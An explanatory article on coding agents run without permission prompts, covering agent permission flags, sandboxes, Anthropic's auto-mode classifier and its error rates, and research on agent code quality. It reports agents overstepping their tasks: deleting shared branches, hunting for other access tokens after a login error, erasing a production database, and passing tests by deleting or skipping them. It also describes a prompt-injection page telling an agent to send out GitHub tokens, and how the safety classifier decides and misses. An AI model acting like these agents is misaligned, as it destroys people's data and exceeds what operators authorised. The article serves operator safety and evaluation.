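# Coding agents in "YOLO mode" and open-source projects: code quality, review and accountability

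## What YOLO mode is, and what permission prompts do and do not protect

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes a task. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Most coding agents can pause before a risky step, such as running a command or changing a file, and request approval from the operator, the person who gives the agent its task and lets it run. This request is called a permission prompt. YOLO mode, from the slang "you only live once", is any setting under which the agent acts without permission prompts, so the operator can do something else while it works.

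The choice to run an agent without prompts affects other people when the code leaves the operator's computer, as it often does. Agents now work on open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, copy and change, and on which much other software depends. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) cites one large study that found close to 30% adoption of coding agents on GitHub, the main host of open-source code, and another that found 76% adoption among new projects. These figures don't measure the share of code that agents write. They also don't show how many of those agents ran without prompts, because a project's history doesn't normally record the permission setting behind a change.

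The nearest thing to a figure on how often people use YOLO mode comes from a vendor. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) report that 13.4% of one week's interactive command-line sessions with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, started with all approvals switched off. The figure covers only one product and excludes users who switched approvals off partway through a session.

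### How an agent fixes a bug

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model plus an ordinary program that calls it in a loop. The program sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as reading a file, replacing some lines or running a shell command. The model returns either a message or a request to use a tool. If it returns a request, the program carries it out, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop normally ends when the model returns a message with no tool request.

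Nothing outside the model has to confirm that the work is done. Gnosis Research Center's *Claude Code*, a university guide to the tool, therefore advises users to tell the agent how to run the project's tests and have it keep working until they pass, so that when it stops at least depends on an outside check.

A permission prompt comes after the model requests an action and before the program carries it out. The program, not the model, enforces the permission rules, according to Anthropic's documentation. An operator who writes "don't delete anything" in the task influences what the model will try, but setting a rule against deletion changes what the program will carry out.

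In a small bug adapted from an example in the Gnosis guide, a function called `parse()` returns nothing when it receives empty input, but it should raise an error. In Claude Code's Manual mode, where only reading is allowed without approval, the fix might go like this.

1. The operator describes the bug and asks for a fix and a test.
2. The model requests a search for `parse()` and opens the file that defines it. No prompt appears.
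3. The model requests a run of the existing tests. This is a shell command, so a prompt appears.
4. The model requests an edit to the source file. A second prompt appears, this time about a change to code.
5. The model requests another edit, to add the new test. Third prompt.
6. The model requests a fresh run of the tests. Fourth prompt. If a test fails, the loop goes back to step 4 and the prompts start again.
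7. The model requests a commit, which records the change in the project's history along with a short message. Fifth prompt.
8. The model returns a summary, and the loop ends.

That makes five prompts for a fix of perhaps six lines. Giri and Raina report that Kiro users had the same experience, with the agent pausing before it ran the tests, before it made the edit, and before it ran the tests again. Each prompt made sense on its own, but after enough of them, many users turned the prompts off entirely.

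### The range of settings

Several settings fall between five prompts and none. The table lists the current flags. The Claude Code flags come from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, and the Codex flags come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. For Gemini CLI, Google's *Core concepts* defines the modes, and an unofficial reference, cheatsheets.zip's *Gemini CLI*, lists the matching flags.

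| What runs without a prompt | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Reading only | `--permission-mode default` (Manual) | `--sandbox read-only --ask-for-approval on-request` | `--approval-mode=default` |
| Reading and file edits | `--permission-mode acceptEdits` | `--sandbox workspace-write --ask-for-approval untrusted` | `--approval-mode=auto_edit` |
| Commands inside a sandbox | Manual mode, then `/sandbox` with auto-allow | `--sandbox workspace-write --ask-for-approval on-request` | `-s` adds a sandbox; the approval mode is a separate choice |
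| Whatever a second model lets through | `--permission-mode auto` | the line above plus `-c approvals_reviewer=auto_review` | none among the approval modes |
| Everything | `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, the same as `--permission-mode bypassPermissions` | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, alias `--yolo` | `--approval-mode=yolo` (the older `--yolo` is deprecated) |

Claude Code and Gemini CLI also have a plan mode, in which the agent explores the code and writes a proposal before it edits anything. The flag is `--permission-mode plan` in Claude Code and `--approval-mode=plan` in Gemini CLI (Google, *Plan Mode*).

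The number of prompts for the `parse()` fix depends heavily on the setting. Under `acceptEdits`, the agent makes the two edits without asking, and three prompts remain. Under Codex's workspace setting, the agent makes the edits and runs the tests without asking. Only the commit needs approval, because the sandbox keeps the folder with the project's history (`.git`) read-only. Auto mode and full bypass would normally produce no prompts.

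A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an agent can reach, and it is separate from the permission prompt. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox sets the technical limits, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. An operator can remove one and keep the other. With `--ask-for-approval never`, Codex never shows an approval prompt but remains confined to the sandbox the operator chose, while `--yolo` removes both controls. People call both settings YOLO mode, although an agent that can write to only one folder and has no network access is much less dangerous than one with full access to the machine. In Claude Code, the bypass flag removes the prompts and the safety checks, and Anthropic tells operators to use it only inside a container or virtual machine, which they have to supply themselves.

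Claude Code keeps a few permission checks even in full bypass mode. Rules that forbid a tool still block it, and rules that require a prompt still trigger one. A command to delete the whole disk or the user's home folder also triggers a prompt, although according to Anthropic's *Permission modes* operators can now turn that one off. A project's own settings file can't switch the bypass on, so downloading a stranger's code and starting Claude Code in it isn't enough to turn on YOLO mode. The first time an operator starts an interactive session with the bypass available, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what happens without permission checks. Other makers' agents make the mode easier to turn on. In Cline, another coding agent, the setting is a checkbox, and Cline's *YOLO Mode* notes that ticking it brings up no confirmation or further warning.

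Defaults probably matter more than any of these flags, since many people never change them. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026), Anthropic announced that from 14 August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, in which a second model, instead of the user, allows or blocks risky actions. Users who had pinned another default kept it. One reason Anthropic gave was that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's own testing.

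Anthropic's documentation says auto mode has since become the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, starting with version 2.1.283. Exceptions include organisations under a health-privacy configuration. Scripted runs, which nobody watches, start in Manual mode unless the operator sets another mode. In a scripted run in Manual mode, the program refuses any action that would need approval. Anthropic also warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". LangChain's *Approval modes*, which documents a coding agent with a similar Auto setting, likewise warns that Auto is a heuristic and does not replace a sandbox.

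Codex already had a different way of limiting prompts. In a folder under version control, it recommends the workspace setting, which lets edits and commands inside that folder run without approval. Someone who installs either tool today and accepts the settings it proposes will see few prompts, so a lack of prompts does not show that the operator is reckless.

Gemini CLI stopped serving consumer accounts on 18 June 2026, and Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* directs those users to the Antigravity products. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reported that companies with the right licences and holders of paid API keys keep access. The successor, Antigravity CLI, has modes called `request-review`, `proceed-in-sandbox`, `always-proceed` and `strict`. Nous Research's *Antigravity CLI* also lists a `--dangerously-skip-permissions`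 flag, which has the same name as the one in Claude Code.

### How a change enters an open-source project

The commit at the end of the `parse()` example exists only on the operator's computer. If the function belongs to a project that other people run, and the operator has no permission to change it directly, the operator first makes a fork, a personal copy of the project on GitHub, and uploads the commit there. The operator then opens a pull request, a proposal that the project adopt the change. It includes a description and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, called a diff.

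In most larger projects, servers then run the automated tests on the proposed version. After that a maintainer, a person with the right to accept changes, reads the diff. The maintainer may ask questions or request another version, and then either merges the change into the project or closes the request. After a merge, most users, including people who have never heard of the pull request, start running the new `parse()` only with the next release, when the maintainers give the current state of the project a version number and publish it.

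An agent can do nearly all of the contributor's part of this process. Auto mode in Claude Code lets the agent upload commits to the repository it is working in and open a pull request that matches the task, with no prompt for either. Anthropic says that by default auto mode blocks a pull request to somebody else's repository unless the operator named that repository. It also blocks the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved. But these limits depend on the operator's setup. Another tool may lack them, the bypass flag removes them, and a maintainer can't tell from outside which of them were on. The project controls the tests, the review and the decision to merge.

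### Commands, code and contributions

People use "YOLO", "vibe coding" and "autonomous agent" almost interchangeably when they complain about machine-written pull requests. The terms describe different practices, and a person can adopt any one of them without most or all of the others.

YOLO mode concerns the commands a coding agent runs without asking permission. By October 2025 the programmer Simon Willison was calling "YOLO mode" the "better name" for the unwieldy flag that turns it on in Claude Code. *Living dangerously with Claude* (Willison, 2025) describes a typical use, getting a newly released text-recognition model to work on an awkward piece of NVIDIA hardware. Willison started a fresh container, told Claude Code to figure it out and had breakfast. The job took 40 minutes and three further instructions. Tool makers have since adopted the name, though Google's glossary for Gemini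 CLI expands it as "You Only Look Once" rather than the usual "You Only Live Once".

Suppose an operator runs the `parse()` fix in YOLO mode, then reads the whole diff, rewrites the clumsy error message and opens the pull request personally. Although the agent ran its commands without confirmation, a person still read all of the code and decided to submit it.

Vibe coding, in its strict sense, means programming without reading the code the model produces. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in February 2025 for a way of programming in which one would "forget that the code even exists". Many people now use it for any programming by plain-language instruction, which drops the part that matters here, that no person has read the result. Vibe coding doesn't require YOLO mode. Karpathy's editor offered its changes for approval, but Karpathy pressed "Accept All" every time and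 no longer read the diffs. An operator who answers yes to all five prompts in the `parse()` example without looking has also vibe-coded the fix, even with every prompt switched on.

Some projects have rules specifically for the remaining case, a contribution with no person behind it. The policy of uv, a widely used tool for managing Python packages, supports AI as a coding aid but includes the rule, quoted by Hora and Robbes, "We do not allow autonomous agents." Storybook, a tool for building user interfaces, also welcomes AI assistance but wants "a real person" behind every issue and pull request.

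When an agent runs unattended, nobody can answer a permission prompt, but the agent's actions can still be restricted. For example, a nightly job could start Claude Code in `dontAsk` mode, which blocks any action outside an approved list. The agent could raise one version number in a configuration file and open a pull request, and a maintainer could read both changed lines and merge them the next morning. In this case, the operator approved the permitted commands in advance and the maintainer read the code before merging it, but nobody decided that this contribution was worth sending.

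Keeping these apart matters when a project sets rules for contributions. YOLO mode leaves no reliable trace in a pull request, so a ban on code written that way is hard to enforce. If the project instead requires contributors to have read their code, or to submit it themselves, maintainers can at least ask questions and judge the answers.

### What a prompt can catch

A permission prompt protects the machine the agent runs on and whatever that machine can reach. It gives the operator a chance to stop a deletion in the wrong folder or a forced upload that overwrites colleagues' work. It can also help against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. Willison shows an example by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which a web page contains instructions to find GitHub access tokens and send them to an outside address, worded as a friendly request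 for help with "debugging". The page could trick the coding agent OpenHands into doing this. With prompts on, the operator would have a chance to see the strange command before it ran.

Permission prompts don't fully protect the machine, though. A user who approves a test run allows whatever code is in the test files to run, including code the agent wrote a minute earlier, and the command looks the same whether or not that code is harmful.

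Permission prompts can miss mistakes in the code itself. Suppose the new `parse()` also raises its error for input made up only of spaces, and some users depend on such input. All five prompts would look normal, because the edits touch the right files, the tests pass without covering this case, and the commit is ordinary. The damage would come after the release, on other people's computers, which the operator's prompts do not protect. A reviewer who read the diff and checked whether the function now behaves as it should might have caught the mistake. The contributor and a maintainer can both review code line by line even if the agent wrote it in YOLO mode, and confirming every prompt does not ensure that anyone has read the code.

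In Manual mode, however, some prompts do concern code, since Claude Code asks before it edits a file. The Gnosis Research Center lists it as a drawback of YOLO mode that the operator loses the natural moment to think "wait, why is it touching that file?" This loss matters, particularly when an agent strays from its task early and then builds an hour of work on the detour.

Approving edits one prompt at a time is still a poor way to review code. The operator sees each fragment separately, in the order the agent writes them, often before any test has run. People also get used to saying yes, and Kiro's users approved 97.1% of the requests they saw. Someone who reads the diff at the end sees the same edits together and has the test results. Anthropic recommends `acceptEdits` to people who would rather check changes afterwards than approve each one.

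Reading the diff can't replace control over actions either. An agent may have contacted a server or opened files outside the project, and neither shows up in the changed lines. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) makes this argument and cites a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of the respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of agent action without a close look. The survey is small and relies on self-reports, but the pattern is believable. A maintainer who wants to know whether a contributor has read the diff will have to ask, because the permission setting doesn't show that.

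## Setting up an unattended run

Nobody is there to stop a bad command during an unattended run, so the operator has to limit the possible damage beforehand. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, names three risks. The agent can delete or mangle files the operator cares about. An attacker can make the agent send out source code, or the passwords and keys it can see. An attacker can also use the machine to attack someone else, which hides where the attack comes from.

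Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes of dangerous actions: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. An agent is overeager when it works towards the user's goal but does more than the user authorised. A practical test for this, from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), is whether a reasonable user who saw the full diff and its effects would be surprised or annoyed.

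Anthropic's internal incident log has several such cases. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project's history). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another agent hit a login error partway through a task and started searching configuration files for other access tokens. In other cases, agents uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a production database used by real customers.

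An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect. For example, it might assume a shared database is a test copy. In one case from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its task and the contents of a web page both as text, so it can mistake a sentence on the page for an instruction. The last cause is a model that pursues a goal of its own. When auto mode was new, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it.

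Some of these failures have caused serious data loss. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent from the programming platform Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025. In 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor erased PocketOS's production database and the backup on the same volume.

An operator can rarely predict which of the four causes will occur, but most of the precautions don't depend on knowing that. If the production password isn't on the machine, neither an overeager agent nor an attacker can use it.

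### Limiting what the agent can reach

The operator should first choose a disposable place to run the agent, such as a container (an isolated environment on the operator's own machine), a virtual machine, or a rented computer. It should hold a fresh copy of the project and no personal files, and the operator should delete it afterwards. If a command wipes everything, the operator then only has to spend a few minutes setting it up again. Willison's favourite is GitHub Codespaces, which provides a container on one of Microsoft's machines. Docker's documentation describes a ready-made sandbox that starts Claude Code with its permission prompts off and keeps the login credentials outside it.

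Isolating the agent is somewhat inconvenient because the operator has to reinstall the project's tools and Docker's sandbox doesn't load personal settings. Willison thought in 2025 that most people skipped these precautions and took the risk.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is easier to set up but covers less. Anthropic says that it is off by default and limits only shell commands, while the agent's own file and web tools run outside it. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder and a few other places, but it can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. In full bypass mode, the agent can also rerun a failed command outside the sandbox without a prompt. An operator who relies on this sandbox overnight should set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, which turns off that retry, and `failIfUnavailable` to true, so that Claude Code won't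 start without the sandbox. Docker commands and some test tools fail inside the sandbox. Full bypass mode still needs a container even when the sandbox is on.

The next step is to limit which servers the agent can reach. An agent that can't reach an unknown server can't send it a password or attack it, even if a web page tells the agent to. The limit has to be in place before the run because a leaked credential can't be recalled, as *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that shows the agent its file changes after each command and lets it reverse them. Harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks with this system and 19.7% with no approval step. The gap is small enough to be noise, but the system clearly didn't help in that test.

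The simplest arrangement is to download everything the project needs and then disconnect the agent from the network. If the agent needs some access, the operator can allow a short list of addresses. In Claude Code's sandbox that list starts empty, but bypass mode lets commands reach unlisted addresses unless the operator turns on `strictAllowlist`. Broad entries weaken the protection. Anthropic warns, for example, that allowing all of github.com can let data leak out. A strict list will also cause failures, usually when the agent tries to install a package.

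Many tasks need no credentials. When a task does need them, Willison recommends giving the agent access to a test system and setting a tight spending limit. To let Claude Code test server configurations on the hosting service Fly.io, Willison created a separate organisation with a $5 budget and a key that worked only there. Keys should also expire soon after the run, so that a leaked key soon stops working, though a job that takes longer than expected may then lose access before it finishes.

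The agent's work should go to a separate branch, with a token that can't merge changes or publish releases. Telling the agent to stay on that branch isn't enough. Anthropic says that, by default, auto mode lets the agent upload to any branch of the repository it is working in, including the default branch, which usually holds the project's main version. Branch protection on GitHub and similar services can block such uploads whatever mode the agent runs in. Keys for publishing packages should stay on another machine. Somebody then has to merge the work by hand, or a week of nightly runs will leave seven unmerged branches.

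### Writing the task and keeping a log

An agent is more likely to exceed its task when the prompt doesn't state what it has permission to touch. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code without approval checks on pairs of tasks that differed only in whether they included a block of text stating those permissions. Claude Code never went out of bounds with the block, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. Removing the block raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model they compared across agents.

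Qu and colleagues treat stated boundaries as a problem for anyone designing a test, since an agent that follows a stated boundary hasn't shown that it can work one out. For an operator, stated boundaries are useful because writing a few lines of text takes almost no effort. In one of their examples, a casual request to tidy a folder led Claude Code to delete every file in it, including the only copy of the production credentials.

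The task also needs a stopping condition. Willison finds that agents do best on problems with clear success criteria, and a passing test suite is the usual one. But an agent can also make tests pass by deleting or skipping the ones that fail, which *Probing agent overeagerness* counts as overeager behaviour. For the `parse()` bug, the written task might look like this:

```text
Make parse() raise an error when its input is empty. Add a test.
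Change only src/parser.py and tests/test_parser.py.
Do not delete, skip or weaken any existing test.
Finished: the whole test suite passes.
Stop early: after five failed attempts, or if another file must change.
Commit to the branch agent/parse-empty and list anything left undone.
```

A narrow scope takes a few minutes to write and sometimes makes the agent stop when a sensible person would have carried on. Leaving the scope open is worse, particularly in auto mode, which encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. A time limit on the container also helps because it ends the run whatever the model does.

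Auto mode blocks actions that the user has ruled out in conversation, but it reads those statements from the transcript each time. In a long session, the program may drop them when it shortens the transcript to save space, so anything that must never happen belongs in a deny rule.

Finally, the operator needs a log. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session as a `.jsonl` file in the user's configuration folder. If that folder is inside a disposable container, the transcript is deleted with the container, so the operator has to copy it out first. The next morning, the operator can check the log for blocked actions and for commands unrelated to the task. The log may also contain secrets that the agent read, so it should stay out of the repository.

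### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, released on 24 March 2026, checks individual actions and works both inside and outside a container. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presents it as a safer alternative to the bypass flag for long tasks.

Most actions never reach the second model, called the classifier. Claude Code first applies the operator's own rules, and it lets through tools that only read or search. It also lets the agent edit most files inside the project folder, on the grounds that people can review those edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. When auto mode starts, Claude Code also suspends very broad permissions, such as one that approves every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

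The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic reports that the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and that adding the second cut this to 0.4%. The second stage also raised the share of real overeager actions let through from 6.6% to 17%, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

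The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad command and keeps text from a hostile web page from reaching the classifier directly. A separate check scans tool output for injected instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads it.

By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the servers already configured for that project. Organisations can add their own repositories, storage and domains, as Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains. Otherwise, the classifier may block routine work on internal systems.

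When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the task. In an interactive session, the permission prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. A scripted run has no user to answer prompts, so it continues without the blocked action and may end normally with an incomplete result.

The classifier, like a person answering a permission prompt, is often given a command but not the code it will run. Wu and colleagues cite `make clean`, which removes temporary files in one folder and deletes the source code in another, depending on the project's build file. They tested 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a harmful tool. The harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks with auto mode and 71.6% without any approval step. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%.

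These results are stronger evidence about auto mode's design than about the product most people use, because Wu and colleagues used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier. The runs without approval also used a different agent program. Still, the results support running auto mode inside a container rather than as a replacement for one.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, or about 40. The test on dangerous actions was much smaller, with 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused at the time or someone had flagged afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of these, or about 9.

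With so few cases the true rate could be quite different. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 9/52 and *n* = 52 this gives 0.196 ± 0.102, or roughly 9% to 30%. The interval accounts only for random sampling error. The 52 cases exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and Anthropic used the same cases to tune the classifier's first stage, so performance on new cases could be worse than the published figure. The classifier ran on the model Sonnet 4.6 at the time and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, so the current rate may be lower.

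In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history on the server. This is another reason to spell out the task.

Whether 17% is a lot depends on the alternative, which is manual approval. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of permission prompts, a little below Kiro's figure. It calls the loss of attention from so much clicking "approval fatigue". Most requests deserve approval, so the 93% isn't an error rate, but someone who approved that share at random would stop only 7% of dangerous actions.

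Anthropic said in August that auto mode catches more than manual review, based on a study of 1,053 paid developers. The researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic says auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. Paid testers may be less careful than people working on their own projects, but that probably doesn't fully explain such a wide gap. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly clicking through prompts, but objected that 11% of the harmful actions would still have gone ahead.

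Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection with 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on the same models in full bypass mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so very little of the resistance can be credited to auto mode rather than to the models themselves. The scenarios were also written against an older Claude model. If repeating a scenario always gave the same result, zero successes in 72 would still be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 4%. Willison asked for more independent confirmation and still preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

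Anthropic ran or paid for all of the tests behind these favourable figures. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

Suppose that a long run involves 2,000 ordinary actions and 3 dangerous ones, that Anthropic's published rates apply, and that errors are independent.

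- Wrong blocks: 2,000 × 0.004 = 8.
- Dangerous actions that get through: 3 × 0.17 ≈ 0.5, or between 0.3 and 0.9 across the interval.
- Chance that at least one gets through: 1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%.

In full bypass mode, all three would go ahead unless they were among the few actions that Claude Code always checks. A person who refused dangerous commands as rarely as the developers in the study did would let about 2.6 through. Auto mode is clearly better than either, but a 43% chance of a dangerous action is far too high for a machine with production access. In a disposable container with no useful credentials, the same action might destroy only the container. The number of dangerous actions per run is the weakest assumption, since nobody has published a good estimate and a well-defined task may involve none.

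### What leaves the sandbox

A sandbox doesn't check the code the agent writes, and that code is meant to be used outside the sandbox. A commit with the faulty `parse()`, which rejects input made up of spaces, can leave the container as easily as a correct one.

Auto mode checks a little more, because its default rules block commits of code that would send secrets elsewhere when run, and changes that disable security tests. But ordinary edits inside the project skip the classifier because Anthropic expects that people can review them later. Willison makes a similar point about Codespaces, where he says the remaining dangers are that an attacker steals the code in the container or that bad code reaches the attached repository.

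## What unattended agents do to code quality

The final code depends on a long series of decisions, each building on the last, and during an unattended run nobody looks at them until the agent stops. There are good reasons to expect worse code as a result. Measurements from real projects are more mixed, and most compare agents with people rather than YOLO mode with permission prompts.

### How a small mistake grows

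An unattended agent builds later work on its early errors. Suppose an agent fixing `parse()` wrongly assumes that input containing only spaces counts as empty. It writes a helper function with that rule, calls the helper from three other places and adds the rule to the documentation. The reviewer then has to notice that all five edits follow from one misreading, and undo them.

The tests may not help. They are often the only outside check on an unattended run, and they cover only the cases that somebody thought of. If the agent also writes the tests, it will probably write one that expects an error for spaces, and that test will pass. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) summarises research by Hora and colleagues which found that agents' commits also add or change mocks, stand-ins for real parts of the program during a test,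 more often than people's commits do. Mocks are often sensible, but a test that replaces the database with a mock can't show that the code works with the database.

Tests also don't detect duplicated code. Writing a new function is often the quickest way to make a test suite pass, because finding an existing one takes a search and changing it can break other code. But the project then has two functions that do the same job, and someone who later fixes a bug in one may miss the other.

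Small risks add up over a run. In a hypothetical run of 50 steps, if each step independently has a 2% chance of introducing a defect, the chance of at least one defect is about 64%.

- Chance that the whole run is clean: 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.
- If tests catch four in five defects and the agent repairs those, each step leaves a defect only 0.4% of the time. The chance of a clean run rises to 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 82%.

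In real runs, unlike in the example, mistakes cluster. Suppose one run in five starts from a misreading and ends with five defects, while the other four have none. The average is still one defect per run, but 80% of runs are now clean before any testing. Tests that catch four in five defects, each independently, would raise that to about 87% (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8⁵). If the agent wrote the tests from the same misreading, they might catch none of the five, leaving the figure at 80%.

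So clean runs may be more common than the simple calculation suggests, while the bad ones are much worse. Four clean overnight runs in a row are therefore a poor reason to skip reviewing the fifth diff. Agents also detect and fix some of their own errors, but they are less likely to fix something they have assessed as correct.

Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, found a fork in which someone had apparently set an agent to fix all of the project's open issues in rapid succession. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) writes that the fixes dealt with surface symptoms and weren't worth merging. Whoever ran the agent never submitted them.

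### When an agent extends its own code

Most coding benchmarks give an agent a single task, so they can't show whether its earlier choices harm later work. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the requirements change and the agent has to extend the code it wrote before, without being told how to organise it.

The benchmark measures verbosity, which is the amount of redundant code, and structural erosion, which is the concentration of complexity in a few places. Across 15 agents, erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The best agent passed only 14.8% of the checkpoints, but that result is from March 2026 and is a poor guide to today's models.

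The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded as code from 473 open-source Python projects. The human projects also got worse less often over their histories, and by smaller amounts. This comparison is less controlled than the one between checkpoints, since an established project differs from a benchmark exercise in many ways. When the prompt asked for good code, verbosity and erosion started up to a third lower but then rose at the same rate as without the request. Asking for quality in the prompt is therefore worthwhile, but someone still has to clean up the code between runs.

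*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) describes a similar test, RepoReuse, in real repositories. The agent receives one requirement after another while its own earlier code accumulates. RepoReuse scores each turn for passing tests, and separately for how well the agent found existing code, reused it and avoided redundancy. The agents showed systematic weaknesses in reuse.

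Real pull requests show some evidence of the same habit. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 617 pull requests from crewAI, a Python project with many agent contributions. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar meanings get similar numbers even if their wording differs. For each pull request, they compared every new function with every function already in the project and kept the highest similarity. The average was 0.287 for agents, 1.87 times the average of 0.153 for people.

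That is a large gap, but it comes from a single project. Some of it could also come from the measure, which takes the worst case in each pull request. A pull request that adds ten functions has more chances of a high score than one that adds a single function.

Reviewers did not seem to mind the redundancy. In a wider set of 3,858 Python pull requests, Huang and colleagues found less anger and disgust in comments on agents' work than in comments on people's. They suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. However, the software that classified the emotions was trained on general English, and polite comments don't prove that a reviewer missed anything.

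It is less clear whether agents write more code. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese et al., 2026) compared 18,375 agent-supported pull requests in Java projects with 95,759 from people. The median agent-supported change was 93 lines, against 52 for people, although both touched three Java files. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no meaningful difference in size between agent and human pull requests in Python from the same projects and periods.

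### Projects before and after they adopted agents

A project that starts using agents may already have been growing quickly, so its code might have become more complex anyway. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) accounted for this in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* by matching each project that adopted agents to similar projects that had not. They then compared how the two groups changed over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences.

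The results differed depending on whether projects showed signs of having used AI-assisted code editors before. The first column of figures covers 401 projects where agents were the first visible AI tool, and the second covers 117 that had already used AI editors.

| Change after adopting agents | Agents came first | AI editors came first |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Commits per month | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
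| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings from code-checking software | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +8% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) |

"Not significant" means that chance could plausibly explain the change. Complexity here is an automatic score for how hard code is to follow, which rises with things like nested conditions. Complexity rose even where output didn't, and Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for project size because more code normally means more complexity.

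This is probably the best evidence that adopting agents makes code harder to maintain. However, in the projects that already used AI editors, complexity was higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so something other than the agents must explain part of the rise.

The lack of a clear change in duplication doesn't necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues' findings. Ordinary duplication checks detect matching text, while Huang and colleagues looked for functions that do similar things with different code. Agents may rarely copy and paste but still write new code for things the project already does.

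### Smells, churn and reverts by agent

Agents do better in comparisons of individual pull requests. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 in 2,807 GitHub repositories. Five agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027. Kraishan followed the merged ones for 90 days.

The first measure was security smells, which are code patterns that often accompany a security problem, such as a password written directly into the code. A program searched the lines added in 8,933 pull requests for eight types of smell. It found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones (odds ratio 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.85). Much of the gap came from passwords and other credentials, which appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones.

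This result is encouraging about one kind of carelessness, but it doesn't show that agents write safer code overall. A pattern search can't confirm that a smell is exploitable, and it misses flaws that depend on context, such as a page that doesn't check whether a visitor is allowed to see it. Per line of code, the difference between agents and people was negligible. Codex also opened nearly two-thirds of the agents' pull requests, so the combined figure largely reflects Codex. Claude Code had smells in 9.5% of its pull requests, about twice the human rate, but its typical change was also much larger.

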